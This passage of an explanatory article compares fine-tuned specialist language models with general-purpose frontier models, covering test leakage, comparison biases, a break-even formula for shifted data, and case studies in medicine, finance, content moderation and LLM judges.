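Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that the type of test made less difference. They fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on a test's training questions, then compared the two. On exam-style questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, but their average gain was only 1.6 points. On questions about real clinical notes, they won 6.7%, tied 90.7% and lost 2.7%.

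Most of the medical models were trained on research articles, which probably have more in common with exam questions than with doctors' hurried notes. None of their developers had tested them on questions about real notes. A hospital that read only the exam results would have expected an advantage it was unlikely to see with its own records.

Leaked test questions can favour either the specialist or the general-purpose model. Questions that were already in the base model's pre-training data help both the base model and the specialist fine-tuned from it. Dorfner and colleagues made this point about the journal cases, which had been available online. Only the specialist benefits if the questions entered during fine-tuning. Clinical Camel's training data included 4,000 MedQA questions, and OpenBioLLM's developers didn't disclose their training data. A frontier model with more recent training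 data may have seen questions that neither the base model nor the specialist has.

*LiveClin* (2026) is a clinical benchmark designed to avoid such leaks. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025, were the only models to do slightly better than attending physicians, and both did worse than chief physicians. The paper found that newer general-purpose models weren't reliably better at clinical reasoning, and it recommends more training aimed at medicine.

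Either a specialist or a general-purpose model can come out ahead because it was compared with weak models. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), medical models beat Llama 2 models of three sizes on every reasoning dataset, but GPT-4 beat them all. A comparison with Llama 2 alone would have made medical training look like the best choice.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* that emergency departments may not need medically fine-tuned models, but their comparison was unfair to the specialists. Several of the eight medical models were built to summarise or simplify text, and one to pick out medical terms, mainly in Chinese. In a fairer comparison, between the two most closely matched models, Llama-3-8B scored 59.7% on MedQA and 74.8% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, while a medical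 version scored 57.2% and 74.0%.

The shop could introduce any of these biases when it compares its specialist with a generalist:

| Source of bias | Tends to favour | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages come from the same web form as the training messages | Specialist | Test on phone transcripts as well |
| A model has already seen the test messages | That model | Use messages written after all the models' training ended |
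| One side has an outdated or unsuitable model | The other side | Include the specialist's base model and a current frontier model |
| The shop tunes the prompt for one model | That model | Tune every prompt with equal effort, on separate messages |
| The grader accepts only one answer format | Usually the generalist | Accept any answer that clearly names one label |
| A small difference counts as a win | Either | Check whether it could be chance |

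The right grading rule depends on how the shop will use the answers. If its software can only route a message with an exact label, an answer such as "This customer wants a refund" is a failure. A few lines of code could fix that, but reformatting would not help a model that had confused a refund with a delivery problem.

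## When is a specialist still the better choice?

A specialist is still the better choice when most of its inputs resemble its training data, or when a generalist would be too slow or too expensive. In several comparisons from 2026, specialists matched or beat frontier models on an organisation's own task. Training and test data mostly came from the same source, so these results are weak evidence of how well specialists would compare after the data changes.

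### The break-even share

If a specialist leads on familiar data and trails on shifted data, the choice depends on how common the shifted data is. Let g be the specialist's lead over the generalist on reference data, l its deficit on shifted data, and s the share of inputs that are shifted. The specialist's average lead over all inputs is

(1 − s)g − sl

and it reaches zero when

s = g / (g + l)

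Below that share the specialist makes fewer errors overall, and above it the generalist does.

For example, *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* reports accuracies for Mistral-7B fine-tuned on SciFact, with HealthVer as the shifted data.

| Model | SciFact | HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on SciFact | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 85.8% | 56.0% |
| Difference | g = 1.8 | l = 7.1 |

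The break-even share is 1.8 / 8.9, or about 20%. On these figures, Mistral-7B is the better choice if fewer than one claim in five resembles those in HealthVer.

The break-even share depends on the training data. When Mistral-7B was trained on the same number of HealthVer examples instead, it led GPT-4o by 10.0 points on HealthVer and trailed it by 13.4 on SciFact. The two models would then break even if 43% of the inputs resembled SciFact and the rest resembled HealthVer.

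Some comparisons have no break-even point. In the shop's first example, the specialist did better on both web-form messages and phone transcripts, so it was the better choice whatever the mix of the two.

The 20% figure is also very uncertain. Of the 450 claims in the SciFact test, Mistral-7B was right and GPT-4o wrong on 48, and the reverse happened on 40. Mistral-7B's lead is therefore eight claims, which is not statistically significant. A 95% range for the lead runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the break-even share could be anywhere from zero to about 45%, even if the HealthVer deficit is exactly right.

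### When some errors cost more

The formula treats every error as equally bad. If an error costs c₁ on average on reference data and c₂ on shifted data, the break-even share becomes

s = c₁g / (c₁g + c₂l)

The share falls from 20% to 8% if errors on HealthVer-type claims count three times as much as other errors, and rises to 43% if errors on SciFact-type claims do instead.

Two models can also make different kinds of error on the same data. Mistral-7B never missed or misused SciFact's "not enough information" label. All 56 of its errors therefore reversed a verdict, calling a supported claim refuted or a refuted claim supported. GPT-4o made 64 errors, but its scores on the three labels imply that only about 20 were reversals. In the rest, it withheld a verdict when there was enough evidence or gave one when there wasn't.

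Suppose a reversal counts k times as much as any other error. Mistral-7B's weighted error total is then 56k and GPT-4o's is about 20k + 44, so GPT-4o has the lower total once k exceeds about 1.2. A health website would probably weight reversals much more heavily than that, in which case the specialist has no lead on SciFact to offset its deficit on HealthVer.

The specialist is cheaper to run. At early 2026 prices, GPT-4o cost $1.30 per 1,000 claims, 44.5 times as much as Mistral-7B, which cost about 3 cents. That ratio overstates the specialist's advantage, however, because on HealthVer GPT-4o got 71 more claims right per 1,000 for an extra $1.27. That is less than two cents for each error avoided, which most users checking medical claims would accept.

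### Financial documents

In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab reported one of the clearest leads for a specialist over general-purpose models. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six tasks that the fund's investors do every day, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate begins in an email.

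PYMNTS's news report *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* says the specialist averaged 84.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost 13.8 times less per task. The specialist was built on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, according to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment*.

The prompts gave the frontier models a fair chance. With a plain description of each task, five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged between 46% and 50%. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to between 74% and 78%, and automatic prompt optimisation added nothing further. With only the plain prompts, the fine-tuned model's lead would have been about 35 points instead of 6.5.

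Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, and the fund's experts also labelled the training data. A model can therefore do well by learning one firm's taste. Bridgewater wanted that, but it means the test favours a model trained on the firm's labels. A test on documents written after the training data was labelled, or on another firm's judgments, would better measure robustness.

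Both companies also had an interest in the result. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from the companies' internal evaluation. Thinking Machines earns its revenue from a fine-tuning tool called Tinker, and Fortune (2026) names Bridgewater as a customer. The newest frontier model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, came out in May 2026 and has since been superseded.

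Later in the year, Bridgewater (2026) reported a similar lead for a model that turns questions into database queries. After training on one version of a benchmark called BIRD, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on another version that experts had checked. Bridgewater also tested a second specialist on two harder benchmarks from a different source, and reported gains of 12% and 14% over the same base model trained on BIRD's original data. These gains show that cleaner training data helped after a shift, but not whether the specialist would still have beaten a frontier model.

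### Policy checks at Airbnb

Airbnb has a strong practical reason to use a specialist, even though the specialist is only about as accurate as the best generalists. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes a classifier that checks whether content breaks Airbnb's pricing and payment rules. The classifier runs thousands of times a minute and has to respond within 200 milliseconds, because the content can't appear until the check is finished.

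Fine-tuning Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective weights, on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 on 10,000 held-out examples from 0.563 to 0.902. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, or an F1 of about 0.88. A longer prompt with worked examples improved the frontier models by one to three points, which brought them roughly level with the fine-tuned Gemma model.

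The specialist's score is slightly inflated because Gibson and Elmalaha tried many confidence thresholds on the test data and reported the best F1. They couldn't do this for models that answer only true or false. They found nearly the same ranking with other measures, so the inflation probably doesn't change the conclusion.

The models differ much more clearly in speed and price. The specialist typically took 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900. At Airbnb's volume, the frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as one graphics processor running the specialist. The specialist also outputs a score, so Airbnb can raise the threshold if too much legitimate content is being blocked. With a model that gives only a verdict, Airbnb would have to rewrite the prompt, which might not have the intended effect.

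A specialist's cost advantage depends on traffic, because a rented processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The frontier models were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. A shop that receives 500 messages a day gets about one every three minutes, so it would save nothing by renting a processor full time.

Airbnb's engineers tested a model built with their own internal software, so they too had an interest in its success, though they weren't selling it. The test examples came from the same task as the training examples. Gibson and Elmalaha themselves recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for tasks that change from week to week, which suggests that the specialist's advantage depends on the task staying the same.

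### Medical codes

Entity linking matches phrases in a patient's notes to the standard codes hospitals use for diseases, tests and treatments. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 272 discharge summaries from one database, using 204 for training and 68 for testing. The table shows F1 and the share of output codes that don't exist in the code system.

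| System | Trained on these summaries | F1 | Non-existent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Yes | 77.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 61.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 44.1% | 17.8% |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | No | 22.4% | 0% |

KIRI, which won an earlier competition on this dataset, uses a dictionary rather than a fine-tuned language model. It can only output codes from its list, whereas a language model writes a code digit by digit and can invent one. A lookup would catch the invented codes but wouldn't supply the right ones. Even when the researchers marked the phrases for it, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct code only 45% of the time, or 52% excluding invented codes.

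Amazon's product is also a medical specialist, yet it did far worse than all three generalists, even though the researchers gave it credit if any of its top five suggestions was correct. KIRI's lead therefore seems to depend on having been trained on summaries labelled in the same way as the test. Whether a phrase such as "blood glucose" should get a code at all is partly a convention that a system has to learn.

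Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product. They used that product to relabel the summaries, filtered out mistakes with Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept many of the original labels. The product scored 89.9% on the resulting labels. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison and include it only as an upper limit. The new labels may also have affected the gap between KIRI and the generalists, since KIRI was trained on them and the generalists were given none of them.

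### How much do real inputs change?

The break-even formula requires an estimate of how much the data will shift, which few studies provide. Seegmiller and Preum come closest by comparing models trained on mismatched prompts with models trained on matching ones.

Place mattered about as much as user group. The prompts were in English and came from nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo. When models trained on prompts from one place were tested on another, they lost 88% of contests against the model trained for the test location and won 1%. Models with older data lost 44%. A larger base model didn't help. Across user groups, Qwen2.5-14B lost 89% of its contests and Qwen2.5-7B lost 88%.

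The losses grew as the training data got older. The researchers divided about a year of prompts into twelve equal periods. In one case, a model trained on the first four periods was tested on prompts from the eighth, where it lost 53% of contests against a model with up-to-date training data and won about 30%.

Near-copies may explain part of the large gap between user groups. Heavy users often resend the same template with small changes, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. When a model is trained and tested on prompts from the same group, its training data may therefore contain near-copies of the test prompts. A business would keep this advantage only while its customers kept using those templates.

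These percentages can't replace l in the formula, because a lost contest means a judge preferred the other answer, and the losing answer could still be usable. The contests also included no generalist. The lesson for the shop is that messages from a new group of customers may be a bigger threat than a few months of ageing.

### Judges that face newer models

Models that grade other models' answers show how well a specialist holds up as its inputs keep improving. An early study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), compared four fine-tuned judges with GPT-4. The judges had 7 to 13 billion weights and did about as well as GPT-4 on tests built like their own training data. JudgeLM-7B, for example, scored 82.4% on its own test, and GPT-4 scored 84.2%.

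The four fine-tuned judges scored 49% to 55% on conversations with several turns, which none of them had trained on, while GPT-4 scored 67%. They also did worse than guessing on all four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer was better written or more detailed, while GPT-4 picked the right answer 64% to 77% of the time. The judges had apparently learned to prefer polished answers, which worked on their own tests. When they passed their least confident cases to GPT-4, they matched its performance at half the cost.

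Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, directly tested how fine-tuned judges age. They gave the judges hard mathematics questions, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. A judge scored a point only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The older answers came from models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and the newer ones from stronger models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. The table shows results for questions that were new to the judges.

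| Judge | Older answers | Newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, untuned | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-24B, trained on older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Ministral-8B, untuned | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B, trained on older answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B, trained on newer answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |

The Mistral-24B judge trained on older answers lost 6.2 points on newer ones, while its untuned base lost 2.7. For Ministral-8B, the untuned model lost more than the specialist, but it started not far above chance and had less to lose. Both specialists still scored more than 24 points above their base models on the newer answers. Singh and colleagues didn't test a frontier model as a judge, so their results don't establish whether one would have overtaken the specialists.

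Retraining on newer answers raised Mistral-24B's score by about 6 points and Ministral-8B's by nearly 8. On older answers, Mistral-24B's score fell by about 3 points, while Ministral-8B's rose. Ageing did less harm on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of questions that depends more on knowledge, where Mistral-24B lost only 1 point.

New questions were a bigger problem than newer answers. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer answers scored 81.3% when it had seen the question in training and 71.1% when it hadn't. It may have memorised the solutions to some training questions. A company that checked its judge on training questions would overestimate its score on new ones by about 10 points.

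### A test that could settle the choice

An ordinary test set is drawn at random from the same data as the training set, so it can't show how a model performs when the data changes. A better test is to hold out a whole group from the training data and test the model on it. The group might be a time period, a site, a source or a set of users, whichever is likely to change in practice.

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of held-out group matters. Its models read a conversation between two people from different countries, decide when a cultural disagreement needs a mediator, and write what the mediator should say. The researchers fine-tuned three small models, then retrained each one without one group of conversations and tested it on that group. The groups were conversations about people's tolerance of their neighbours, conversations based on the five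 most common scenario descriptions, and conversations involving China, Canada or Japan. The table shows how often each model stepped in at the right moment.

| Model | Ordinary test | New topic | New scenario texts | New countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.9% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 79.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 91.8% | 76.1% | 73.9% | 39.0% |

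Only the new countries clearly affected the two larger models' timing. The quality of their writing fell more sharply there, from about 4.2 to about 2 on a five-point scale. A developer who tested only new topics and new scenario texts would have concluded that these models were robust.

The country test also shrank the training set, which is an easy mistake to repeat. Holding out three countries removed 905 of the 1,661 conversations and left 756, while the topic test left 1,331. Some of the fall in performance may come from having less training data. Training another copy on 756 conversations chosen at random from all countries would separate this effect from the effect of unfamiliar countries.

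All the conversations also came from GPT-4o-mini, which was told to start the conflict at a chosen turn. The specialists may have learned to recognise how that model writes conflict. None of the three tests would reveal this, because the same model wrote the held-out conversations. Testing for it would require real conversations.

The best prompted generalist, Llama-3.3-70B, found the right moment in only 35.8% of the ordinary conversations. The two larger specialists did far better, even on held-out countries. But the generalists, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old or small by 2026 standards, and Lee and colleagues didn't test them separately on the held-out countries.

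The shop could run its own version in five steps:

1. List the changes it expects, such as phone transcripts or customers in India, and collect labelled messages for each. Messages from the latest two months can stand in for future ones.
2. Remove each group completely from the training data, including near-copies such as messages that follow the same template.
3. Train the specialist on what remains. If a group was large, also train a copy on a random sample of the same size that includes the group.
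4. Spend as much effort on the generalist's prompt as on the specialist's settings, and tune both on messages outside the final test.
5. Report both models' scores for every group, with the number of messages and the kinds of error.

About 400 labelled messages per group is a reasonable target. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the messages, as with Mistral-7B and GPT-4o on SciFact, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 4 points. With 100 messages it is about 9 points, which is too large to detect most of the differences that matter.

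The break-even formula extends easily to several groups. Multiply the specialist's lead in each group by the share of messages expected from that group, then add up the results. Suppose the shop tests a stronger generalist than before and gets these scores:

| Group | Expected share | Specialist | Generalist | Lead × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older web-form messages | 70% | 90% | 86% | +2.8 |
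| Latest two months | 15% | 88% | 86% | +0.3 |
| Phone transcripts | 10% | 75% | 83% | −0.8 |
| Customers in India | 5% | 72% | 84% | −0.6 |

The specialist scores 87.3% overall, 1.7 points higher than the generalist's 85.6%. If phone transcripts grew to 30% of messages by replacing older web-form messages, the generalist would lead by 0.7 points.

The shop could also use both models. It knows which messages come from phone calls or from India, so it can send those to the generalist without relying on the specialist's confidence, which is often unreliable when the data changes. Accuracy would then be 88.7%, higher than with either model alone, and the shop would pay for the generalist on only 15% of its messages.
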